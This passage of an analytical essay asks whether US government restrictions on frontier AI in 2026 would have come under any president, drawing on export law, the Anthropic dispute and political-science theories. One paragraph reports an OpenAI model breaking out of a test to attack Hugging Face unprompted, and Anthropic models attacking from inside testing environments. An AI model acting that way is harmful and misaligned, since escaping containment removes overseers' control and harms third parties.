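# Are Government Restrictions on Frontier AI Predictable Whoever Is in Office?

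## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

In 2026 the United States government began deciding when, and to whom, companies could release frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the best of their time. The administration had promised light regulation, and President Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Tom's Hardware recalled in *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. By May 2026 a renamed Biden-era institute had agreements to evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, Fortune (2026) reported. In June the government barred all non-US nationals from two Anthropic models, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later, which Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*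 (2026) called "flip-flopping". Some observers say any government would have imposed similar controls, because states always move to control technologies that affect their power. Others attribute the controls to this president, his officials and their quarrels.

### The legal instruments

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so officials have had to improvise with older powers, as Michael Froman (2026) complained in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

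An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, based on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing laws. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can revoke it with a signature.

An export control requires government permission before goods, software or know-how go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, including foreign nationals inside the United States. The June ban therefore covered some of the Anthropic employees who had built the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

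A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The law that creates a licence usually also limits the licensor. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a medicine only on grounds that Congress has listed, must give its reasons in writing, and may have to defend the refusal in court.

A supply chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government contracts. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the Pentagon imposed one on Anthropic in February 2026 in a dispute over military uses of the company's models, and a court then issued a preliminary injunction against the designation.

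These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, still called it a de facto licensing regime, meaning that developers need approval in practice although no law requires it. This disagreement affects any test of the claim, because if a restriction is a government act that limits who may build, release, buy, use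 or export a model or its chips, the scheme counts as one only if developers don't dare to skip it.

### Two explanations

According to the structural explanation, the technology and the state's standing interests produce restrictions whoever governs. Ben Thompson made the bluntest case for it in March 2026, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He argued that nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do to a country that has them. If AI is going to be that powerful, a private company that builds it and claims the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the military, and no state will tolerate that. The argument doesn't depend on who is president. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, extended it to every nation-state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", reasoning that a state that loses its monopoly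 on force can no longer enforce its laws.

Both were writing after the Pentagon had moved against Anthropic, but Leopold Aschenbrenner made his forecast in June 2024, before the election. The chapter *IV. The Project* of his *Situational Awareness* predicted that the government would take charge of superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, and the prediction did not depend on who won. A forecast like this is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, but he predicted a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, which goes much further than a temporary ban on foreign users.

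According to the leadership explanation, restrictions depend on which president, officials and coalition are in office. EFF argues that the administration acted inconsistently, cutting back AI rules across the board, including rules against serious threats, and then cracking down on the one company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. Other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. EFF reasons that if the policy had been based on danger, similarly dangerous models would have been treated similarly. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had raised the same suspicion about the Pentagon dispute, asking whether "careful analysis or political considerations" lay behind the decision, as PBS reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

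A person can hold both views, as Ball does. He thinks political involvement was inevitable because a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos affects state sovereignty, and he also thinks officials' "political prejudices" about the company shaped what they did.

### Predicting is not justifying

Neither explanation settles whether the restrictions were right. Aschenbrenner argued that the country would need the government to step in, "regardless of the Administration", but he kept that apart from his main claim, which he called "not normative, but descriptive". In one heading, he writes that the project is inevitable but "whether it's good is not". Readers tend to miss this distinction. John Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, noted that the journalist Nilay Patel took Thompson's column for "a full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber read the same passage as a case against rule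 by corporations. Thompson had written that he did not want Anthropic destroyed. But he is partly responsible for the confusion, because he had also stated a preference rather than a forecast when he wrote that he would rather see elected officials than a San Francisco executive hold this kind of power. Smith's wording is ambiguous too. When he writes that you cannot "reasonably expect" a state to leave such weapons in private hands, he could mean that it won't or that it shouldn't have to.

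People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a bad decision must be an unusual one. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Kevin Frazier (2026) objected that the public learned of the June ban from Anthropic rather than the government, that companies had no warning, and that the legal basis was doubtful. Even if he is right on every count, a different president might have done the same thing. Motive is more informative because it helps cause the decision. If officials acted to punish a company, as EFF contends, that is some evidence that a president without the grudge would have acted differently.

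### Five questions, and two sizes of claim

"Are the restrictions predictable?" bundles together five questions, and a forecaster could get some right and others badly wrong.

1. Does the government restrict frontier AI at all?
2. When does it start? Each administration has an action threshold, the level of capability or perceived danger at which it begins to restrict. The one that applied in June 2026 is hard to identify: CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026) pointed out that the reports behind the ban described abilities that older and Chinese models already had.
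3. With what legal instrument? The same worry could lead to a statute, a licence, an export control or a clause in a contract. Frazier wrote that "no one saw this coming" when the government chose export controls, though he granted that some legal scholars had flagged the possibility.
4. Against whom? A rule can cover every developer above some line, or a single company.
5. By what procedure? Biden's testing institute sat inside the agency that sets technical standards. In May 2026 some officials wanted the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence to oversee reviews, according to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). And when Amazon had concerns about an Anthropic model, it took them to the Treasury Secretary, one of the "improvised channels" that Axios described in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*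 (2026).

The weak claim is that some restriction will come under any president. The strong claim is that much the same restriction will come at about the same time, with a similar instrument, targets and procedure. The political scientist Joseph Nye asked whether America would have become the leading power of the twentieth century under other presidents. He concluded in The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* (2017) that structural forces would probably have produced "some form of American primacy", but that leaders strongly affected its "timing and type". He therefore accepted the equivalent of the weak claim for American primacy but rejected the equivalent of the strong one.

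Nye thought the second half mattered. He wrote that scholars who measure leaders' effect in companies or laboratory experiments sometimes arrive at 10 or 15 per cent, and that an early effect of that size can send events down a very different path because each step limits the options for the next.

The weak claim can be stated so loosely that it cannot fail. Biden's 2023 order already used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to impose requirements on developers of powerful models, as The Cairo Review noted in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. If every such requirement counts and the forecast has no deadline, then of course there will be "some restriction". A version worth testing needs a deadline and a minimum severity. The strong claim could fail in many ways, and structural thinkers disagree about what it should say. Aschenbrenner expected something like a new Manhattan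 Project. *Soft Nationalization* starts from the same pressures but calls that picture "unrealistic and reductive", and forecasts that control over private companies will tighten gradually.

### Why the claim is counterfactual

Both claims are about people who were not president in 2026, and nobody can rerun the year with someone else in the White House. James Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explained why this problem is unavoidable. The "degrees of freedom" available for a causal conclusion equal the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one. One case and one cause give minus one, which supports no conclusion. The analyst therefore has to add cases, and Fearon saw only two ways to do it, either by imagining the same case without the cause or by finding real cases that differ in the cause but are otherwise similar. His examples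 include an argument of the same form as the one at issue here, that any regime in Russia, Soviet or not, would have followed much the same foreign policy.

Because people can imagine whatever cases suit them, Nye limited himself to replacing each president with the most plausible rival. For 2026 that is Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024. Mintz's *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration* (2024) reported during the campaign that the two disagreed about how far to regulate AI. In R Street Institute's *Biden looks to preserve tech, cyber legacy with veto threat*, policy analyst Adam Thierer expected Harris to continue Biden's approach, "steady as she goes".

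Harris is therefore an easy test of the weak claim, since she would have started with Biden's rules in place. Trump is a harder test because he took office determined to remove such rules. For the strong claim, the most useful hypothetical president may be another Republican who made the same promises to industry but had no quarrel with Anthropic, because that changes only one factor.

Political scientists have tended to say that replacing one leader with another makes little difference. Byman and Pollack, who disagree, summarize the view as holding that the international system, domestic politics and institutions "drown out the small voices of individual leaders". Stephen Dyson offers a more useful rule, drawn from the political scientist Fred Greenstein. Leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine, and also when the "room is on fire" and everyone runs for the door, but they matter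 when several courses of action look reasonable. Part of the argument over 2026 is about whether the situation was an emergency in which any leader would have acted the same way.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied deaths of leaders in office because they reasoned that such deaths are unconnected to the economy. Growth rates changed afterwards, most of all in autocracies, where leaders face few constraints. This suggests that a president who acts by order and letter, with no AI statute to follow, will have more personal influence on policy than one who applies a law, although the study measured economic growth rather than AI policy and the United States is not an autocracy.

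### Four kinds of evidence

The claim can be tested on real cases from earlier technologies. Jared Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that nuclear technology, telecommunications, space launch and cryptography took different paths to "the same destination", government authority. The structural explanation is stronger if presidents with opposing views imposed similar controls on such technologies, and weaker if powerful technologies went uncontrolled or if controls came and went with the president. Choosing the cases fairly is difficult, though, because Grogan's rule covers technologies that materially alter "the calculus of state power", and a defender can always say that a technology that escaped control didn't alter it enough. The rule is also about national security uses, and a state can control what its army uses without deciding what a company may sell to the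 public.

A change of president while a technology is developing seems to offer a cleaner test. The structural explanation gains support if a president hostile to the old rules ends up rebuilding them, and the leadership explanation gains support if the rules stay gone as the technology advances. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* found the industry's new situation "awfully similar" to the one under Biden, while Techdirt considered the new plan more stringent and less well thought out. Together, these judgments support the weak claim and count against the strong one. But the models also got much better at hacking over the same period, so comparing Biden in 2023 with Trump in 2026 mixes the effect of changing presidents with the effect of more capable models. Fearon warned about this problem, in which an unexamined cause changes along with the one being studied.

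Other governments face the same technology at the same time, which removes that problem. If governments with different politics start restricting models at about the same level of capability, the pressure probably comes from the technology. If governments with as much at stake don't restrict them, the US restrictions were a choice made in Washington. But most countries have no frontier developer, so a government that does nothing may have nobody to restrict.

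A final test is whether similar companies were treated similarly. Equal treatment of equally capable models would favour the structural explanation, while singling out one company would favour the leadership explanation. Frazier argued that if hacking ability justified the June ban, the administration should have been sending letters to other labs too. But at about the time the ban ended, OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a handful of organisations that the White House had approved, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

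Even if the government targeted only one company, that would not settle the question. Thompson's version of the structural argument predicts that a state will turn on a company that claims a say over the military, but not that it will treat compliant rivals the same way. The government could therefore be punishing defiance, as many governments might, or punishing a political enemy. Anthropic was both defiant and, in Ball's words, "a political enemy of this Administration". To separate the two explanations, it would help to see how the government treats a politically friendly company that defies it, or a political opponent that complies.

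## Why would any government try to control a powerful technology?

Ben Thompson and Jared Grogan published about a week apart in March 2026, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was in the news. Neither set out his case as a list of premises, but together their arguments come to roughly this:

1. Frontier AI already changes what a state can do to its rivals and to people inside its borders, or soon will.
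2. Leaders who see a private company holding such a capability will want authority over it, whatever their party.
3. The state has the means to take that authority.
4. The things that differ between administrations, such as ideology and promises to industry, will not hold leaders back for long.

Therefore any government will restrict frontier AI.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, because a government could secure its own right to use a technology without stopping anyone else from using it.

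### Power and precedent

In Stratechery, Thompson called international law fake because nobody has the power to enforce it against a strong state, then applied the same reasoning inside the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in January that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison literally and wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would want to destroy it. He thought the government would destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepted a subordinate position and left decisions about its models to Congress and the president.

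Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, had argued for the Pentagon's side on democratic grounds, because people can vote out their leaders but not a company's executives. Thompson agreed but called his own argument "much more basic and brutal". His argument would apply equally to a dictatorship. On TBPN, a live technology talk show, he added that any politician would face the issue, not only Trump.

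Neither of Thompson's two outcomes has happened so far. A court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation, and by early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Thompson can answer that his argument hasn't really been tested yet, since he conceded that current models do not yet rival the military.

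Grogan reasoned from precedent. By his account, the state ran nuclear weapons from the start, allowed companies to conduct space launches under licence, regulated privately built telephone networks and then demanded access to them, and treated commercial encryption as a munition. He says that when a technology comes under government authority depends on "capability thresholds, security incidents, and the arrival of foreign parity" (rivals catching up). In his view, all three came together in 2025 and 2026.

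The triggers are the most useful part of Grogan's account, because someone in 2024 could have watched for them. But he named them after the Pentagon had acted, and he gives no figure for how capable a model must be or how close a rival must come, so the triggers could fit almost any year.

Grogan's argument rests on the historical record, so an important technology that escaped government control would weaken it. The same example would do little to weaken Thompson's argument, which depends only on AI resembling nuclear weapons in the power it gives its owner.

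### Is AI that powerful?

The first premise depends partly on what officials expect, because Thompson relies on where the technology is heading, and presidents can differ about that. By the summer, officials had more evidence. *Locked Down*, an essay on AI policy by Anton Leicht, pointed to two kinds of incident. An internal OpenAI model had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being told to. Anthropic's models had launched attacks from inside the testing environments of the UK's AI Security Institute. Leicht expects biology to be the next dangerous field, because developers are now applying the same training techniques there.

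Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", are less impressed. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until the program fails. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to depend on them. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

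The comparison with fuzzers applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them, since a fuzzer does not go on to break into Hugging Face. Still, it shows that a big jump in one hacking skill does not by itself make a government restrict the tool.

### Why leaders would want control

One motive is to preserve the state's monopoly of force. Leicht traces this motive back to the first nation states, which disarmed warlords and aristocrats and later absorbed each new military technology, from tanks to supercomputers. If anyone can run a model that writes cyberattacks or designs pathogens, the state loses some of its advantage over everyone else.

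The need for a large market complicates government control, as Thompson pointed out on TBPN. In Intel's early days, its co-founder Robert Noyce decided to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because chips cost so much to develop that he needed the largest possible market. The need is much greater for frontier AI. Thompson put the industry's capital spending at close to a trillion dollars a year, which companies can recover only by selling to everyone. A government that restricted the models as tightly as nuclear weapons would cut off the revenue that pays for them. That is a good reason to choose something milder, such as delaying releases or selecting the early customers.

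By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Anthropic's Mythos and Chinese labs were racing to catch up, Axios reported. Rivalry with other states gives a government a reason to keep its best models away from an adversary, but also a reason to avoid slowing its own companies down. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described support for both views inside the administration. Economic and technology officials worried about complicating deployment, while the national security community worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack.

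Even people who agree about the danger from China can disagree about the remedy. Amodei wants to stop selling China advanced chips. Thompson would sell it chips a generation or two behind the best, because he fears that a China with no access to AI would gain by bombing TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. So rivalry explains why every president will care about AI, but we can't use it to predict whether a given president will tighten or loosen the rules.

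Officials may restrict a technology because they fear being blamed for the harm it does. Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* relays a New York Times report that officials wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. Officials don't need a theory of sovereignty to have this motive. If an official allows a release and a hospital system goes down, everyone will know whom to blame, but the people who would have benefited from an earlier release may never find out what they missed.

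Leicht explains why companies struggle to calm such fears. When officials ask whether someone will find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, companies can only say that there probably won't be many. He thinks that answer is not good enough for an intelligence official or an alarmed politician. Economic officials seem to share security officials' fears. Lawfare recounted that Kevin Hassett, who ran the White House National Economic Council, called for models to go through safety trials like those for new drugs.

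Of the three motives, fear of blame seems the most likely to influence any president, including one who dislikes regulation. But it only has an effect once a senior official is frightened, which can depend on chance. In Leicht's account, small banks' worries about cybersecurity drew in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and nobody knows which cabinet member will be drawn in next.

### Can a state keep hold of AI?

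*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites electricity, aerospace and the internet as counterexamples. One commenter replied that those industries lacked a choke point, but that AI has one because training a leading model takes an enormous computing cluster, and a government can guard both the cluster and the trained model. Leicht agrees that AI is easy to control, because it depends on centralised infrastructure, volatile investment and the government's goodwill. He adds that a government could use advanced AI to watch for anyone trying to catch up.

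Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that made limits on nuclear weapons enforceable. Researchers everywhere know the core techniques, and adversaries can match the frontier within months. Thompson, whose argument depends on the nuclear comparison, accepts this difference. He said on TBPN that inspectors can track and intercept nuclear material, but that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are only software.

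Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different periods. A handful of companies build the most capable models, so a government can delay a release or decide who gets access first. It has much less power over the same abilities a year later, when other developers have reproduced them and published the weights. The third premise therefore supports short restrictions on the newest models. Longer restrictions would have to cover open-weight models and even ordinary customers' access to capable models, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out.

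### Would the pressure outlast a president?

The fourth premise depends on something that persists from one president to the next, and one candidate is the permanent security bureaucracy. Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, argued that US security policy stayed largely constant from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, although Obama had campaigned against much of it. He borrowed the idea of "double government" from Walter Bagehot, a nineteenth-century writer on the English constitution. In his version, courts, Congress and the president appear to be in charge, while a network of security officials makes most of the decisions. In a review, Clifford Bob put the network at several hundred top intelligence and military officials.

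Glennon lists many Bush policies that Obama continued. Obama kept the Guantánamo prison open, defended detention without trial, continued the cyberattacks on Iran and maintained broad NSA surveillance. But he did end torture, which Glennon acknowledges as an exception. Some of the policies that continued also became far harsher. Obama launched six times as many covert drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush, and his administration used the Espionage Act against leakers eight times in one term, compared with three times in the previous 92 years.

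*Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* judged the theory "only partly correct", because presidents have ample power too, and the White House had led recent policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. For AI, the theory is also better at explaining why policies persist than why they begin. Glennon's officials carried on programmes that already existed, whereas the NSA got its role in choosing covered frontier models from an order that Trump signed. Officials also did not seem to be following a settled plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) described an approach "driven more by whim and influence than an articulated set of principles". The bureaucracy may matter more from now on. Leicht expects the NSA to argue that only people with access to the classified information can judge the models, which would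 make its role hard for a later president to take away.

The other possible explanation is the ratchet effect, which the economic historian Robert Higgs described in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. In an article published by the Independent Institute, he divided it into five stages: normal times, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normal. During retrenchment, the government gives back some, but not all, of the powers it took in the crisis.

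Higgs was careful about what counts as a ratchet. Government was growing before the crisis anyway, so it isn't enough for it to be bigger afterwards. Let S be the logarithm of its size, g its growth rate before the crisis, t1 the start of the crisis and t4 the end of the retrenchment. A ratchet requires that

S(t4) > S(t1) + g × (t4 − t1)

Government must end up larger than it would have been if the old trend had continued, and the gap must last, presumably until the next crisis. Otherwise the crisis only interrupted the trend. Higgs also raised the stronger possibility that the trend itself would have faded without crises to renew it.

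He gave two reasons why the retreat is incomplete. The first is what he called "hard residues", such as new agencies and legal precedents. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, for example, he noted that New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. The second, which he thought more important, is that people who have lived through the expansion come to see it as normal.

Sweden is an awkward case for Higgs. It fought in neither world war, yet its government spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1913 to 64 per cent in 1996, more than in any other country in his table. A commenter in an exchange on Econlib (2014) replied that Sweden went through these crises even without fighting, and that the trend there changed in the 1930s. In Higgs's figures, Swedish spending barely moved between 1913 and 1920, while Britain's doubled, as he would expect. But Sweden's biggest jump,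 from 31 to 60 per cent, came between 1960 and 1980, with no war. The ratchet is one way governments grow, and Higgs never claimed it was the only one.

AI policy shows signs of a ratchet. Biden's testing institute outlasted his order and was still there when Trump's officials wanted models tested. The June ban was short, yet Leicht believes that "no sane AI developer" will now release a frontier model without asking first. That would be the kind of change in expectations Higgs described, though it is far too early to know whether it will last.

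Higgs only partly supports the structural explanation, however, because he denied that a crisis makes new powers technically necessary. A government at war can hire soldiers instead of drafting them, and buy steel instead of seizing it. It often uses compulsion because conscription and price controls hide the cost from taxpayers. Restrictions on AI companies have a similar appeal, since most of their cost doesn't appear in the federal budget.

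Higgs also thought officials are freest in an emergency, when the public wants quick action with little debate. This conflicts with Greenstein's rule that leaders become interchangeable in an emergency. Higgs looks closer to the truth for June 2026, because the government could have asked for a delay, extended its testing agreements or gone to Congress. An emergency makes a president more likely to act, but it also leaves more of the decision to that president.

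### Preparing for control that seems likely

Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He expects a conflict between security hawks, who cannot accept that anyone might own dangerous AI, and people who want wide access and find the likely restrictions nearly as appalling. He expects the hawks to win gradually. At first, developers, fearing something worse, defer to officials who have no clear legal authority. Then the NSA starts seeing models before release and realises that it could intervene. It might never ban anything, since it could delay a release by taking longer over its tests. He predicts that officials will sometimes overreach and retreat, but that some of the restriction will remain each time.

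Leicht's remedies are meant to spread the power around. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass at least a minimal law, and independent evaluators to become better at testing models than the NSA. He therefore accepts the weak claim, but he thinks the procedure is still undecided, and his advice would be pointless if the strong claim were also true.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also assume that oversight is inevitable if AI turns out to be as transformative as the industrial revolution. They note that even a committed libertarian would struggle to defend a free market in nuclear weapons. But they think governments are terrible at predicting technology, and cite a 1992 home-taping law that personal computers soon made obsolete. They advise governments to avoid detailed rules for now and to spend almost without limit on expert staff, secure testing,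 access to information and flexible legal powers. They would accept a 95 per cent chance that the money spent on a given measure is wasted. They fear that an unprepared government will panic and regulate badly, and the June ban, which came two months after they published, looks a lot like that.

The two plans conflict on one point. Winter and Bullock want governments to have as many options as possible, but Leicht worries that officials who have the option to intervene will use it. If he is right, preparing for control makes control more likely, especially if the new capacity ends up in an intelligence agency.

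### Describing and endorsing

Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, accepted that Thompson might be right about how powerful actors behave. But he objected that the column "slips" from describing that behaviour into telling readers what they should accept. He thought this was dangerous because people can stop objecting to unlawful acts once those acts no longer surprise them.

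Thompson had already answered much the same charge on TBPN three weeks earlier. He said the column was "not a normative article" and wished he had included that caveat. He had used "intolerable" to mean intolerable to those with power, not to himself. He also thought the supply chain designation was probably too broad, and he regretted putting the whole burden on Anthropic.

Thompson's answer addresses the accusation that he approved of the Pentagon's conduct, but it doesn't fully address Wiblin's point, because Thompson also gave advice in the column. He told Anthropic to "align itself with that reality", which is good advice only if resistance is hopeless. Wiblin thought the company had a good chance in court and could set a precedent that protected the whole industry. The preliminary injunction suggests he was right to doubt that resistance was hopeless. It also weakens Thompson's forecast,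 since a state that obeys its judges is more constrained than his argument allows.

### Does any outcome fit?

Grogan's version of the structural explanation is the most open to the objection that no outcome could disprove it. He concedes that the US government "ultimately lost the Crypto Wars", its long fight to limit encryption, but still counts encryption as fitting the pattern because the government had first established the principle that it was entitled to access. Either outcome of Anthropic's lawsuit would fit too. If the company loses, he says, the precedent will extend to every vendor, and if it wins, the same confrontation will happen again later.

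Grogan and Leicht both start from a state that wants control, but they reach opposite forecasts about open-weight models because they mean different things by control. Grogan means that the state can use the technology, and thinks the government has a strong interest in having open-weight models freely available, because no company can withdraw a model whose weights the government already holds. Leicht means that the state can stop others from using the technology, and expects these models to be among the first targets of restrictions, because anyone can train the safeguards out. Wiblin made a related point when he called "more" or "less" government control an absurdly crude scale, since people also care how a government intervenes and what it is trying to achieve.

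A defender of the structural explanation can answer the charge by being more specific. Judged by actual restrictions rather than principles, encryption supports the forecast that controls will appear but contradicts the forecast that they will last. Leicht does better than Grogan here because he calls encryption an exception and explains that the technology was too hard to control. His critics can test this, since he will have been wrong if AI proves equally hard to control.

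### Does AI warrant extraordinary measures?

Kapoor and Narayanan object to the restrictions themselves. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of these features: it acts on harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm (such as the maker of a tool that somebody else misuses), and it bypasses the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders. They put voluntary testing before release low on this scale and consider export controls on chips modest, but the June ban would rank much higher.

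Some critics of restricting models would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks wherever they come from. They favour using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, paying researchers who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that restricting models gains a few months at most, and that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could wipe out the benefit. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also raises the concern that keeping models away from bad actors will take money and attention that cyber defences need.

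One objection to relying on resilience is that it takes years to build, while a dangerous model can arrive next month. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that restricting access might help in the short run. But they fear that temporary restrictions would continue indefinitely, because each new model would become a reason for slightly stronger powers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments are likely to ignore resilience measures. These need new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of vetoes and procedures have left Washington bad at all three. A president acting alone can restrict a company, and it feels satisfying to put the burden on the people who built a dangerous technology. The ordinary legislative process can produce narrower rules. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a Senate bill would at first have criminalised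 posting any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, part of the pressure to restrict AI comes from the weakness of Congress, and a country with a more effective legislature might respond differently to the same models.

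## How could the people in office change the outcome?

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a weak Congress leaves presidents to act alone, restrictions on frontier AI depend a good deal on who the president is. The leadership explanation holds only if the law leaves officeholders a real choice and the people who might plausibly hold office would choose differently.

The people who can change the outcome include advisers and the outsiders they listen to. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) says the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the executive order on frontier models hours before it began, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

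### Powers that every president inherits

The June ban probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), although the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the president to control exports of items under US jurisdiction, and the Secretary of Commerce does so on the president's behalf.

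Much of officials' discretion comes from one provision of the U.S. Code, which lets the Commerce Department tell people that they need a licence to export something, "either individually by specific notice" or by changing a regulation. A president can therefore leave a technology alone, publish a rule for everybody, or have the Secretary of Commerce write to a single company.

Lawyers call the individual notices "is informed" letters. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Just Security notes that a public rule often follows. Just Security describes the letters as a way to control activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Although one provision of the Act covers only such weapons, the general provision has no such limit, so the government may not have to argue that a chatbot helps someone build them. Greenberg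 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. For nearly eight years, administrations of both parties could have sent such a letter and, as far as anyone knows, did not.

Congress set limits on export controls. Under the policy in the U.S. Code, the government should use them only after considering the effect on the economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for certain aims. Commerce must have a way to judge whether comparable foreign products would make a control pointless. Under the Code's licensing section, it must also give applicants a reason when it refuses a licence.

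These limits are hard to enforce. With narrow exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that makes agencies consult the public about new rules and lets people challenge arbitrary decisions in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it will struggle to win by showing that the decision was poor. The president must also notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them, so it seems to avoid that requirement too.

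The law thus makes a private letter to one company the easiest option for any president, so the choice of instrument looks more predictable than the leadership explanation would suggest. Just Security made the related point that Commerce may have few other tools unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. But that willingness depends on who is in office, as does the purpose of the letters. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Another official might see the controls only as a way to keep technology from foreign rivals.

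The Defense Production Act lets presidents direct private companies for national defence. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* shows that this includes foreign policy objectives. Congress passed the Act for the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes as different as building missiles and speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

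Congress can take these powers back. In 1953 it let four of the original seven expire, including the power to requisition property and the power to cap prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act's authorisation also lapsed in 1990–91 and in the autumn of 2025, and the extension that followed ran only to 30 September 2026. Still, members of Congress have remained willing to give the next president these powers despite quarrels about particular presidents. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill updating the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

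The supply chain statutes look narrower, but officials still have to decide who fits them. One that covers the military, section 3252 of Title 10, defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Pentagon decided that Anthropic fit that description, though it sounds more like a description of a foreign intelligence service than of an American supplier with unwelcome contract terms.

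Contract terms need the least legal authority. Tillipman, who writes about government procurement, describes three ways a voluntary test can become compulsory in practice. Congress can set a purchasing standard, as it did for technology that disabled people can use, and suppliers may then build everything to that standard because separate product lines cost more. The president can issue an order that officials turn into contract clauses. Or an agency can, without a new statute or rule, give higher marks to bidders whose models have gone through the government's tests. The terms can also reach companies that never deal with the government, because contractors pass them on to their own suppliers.

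The content of these clauses has followed the president's wishes. After Trump signed an order against "woke AI", the Department of Energy made compliance a condition of winning contracts and getting paid. But Tillipman argues that such schemes "outlast the administrations that create them". The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors, for example, grew out of an executive order from 2010. A president probably has the most influence before agencies have written the clauses and companies have got used to them.

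### How presidents steer agencies

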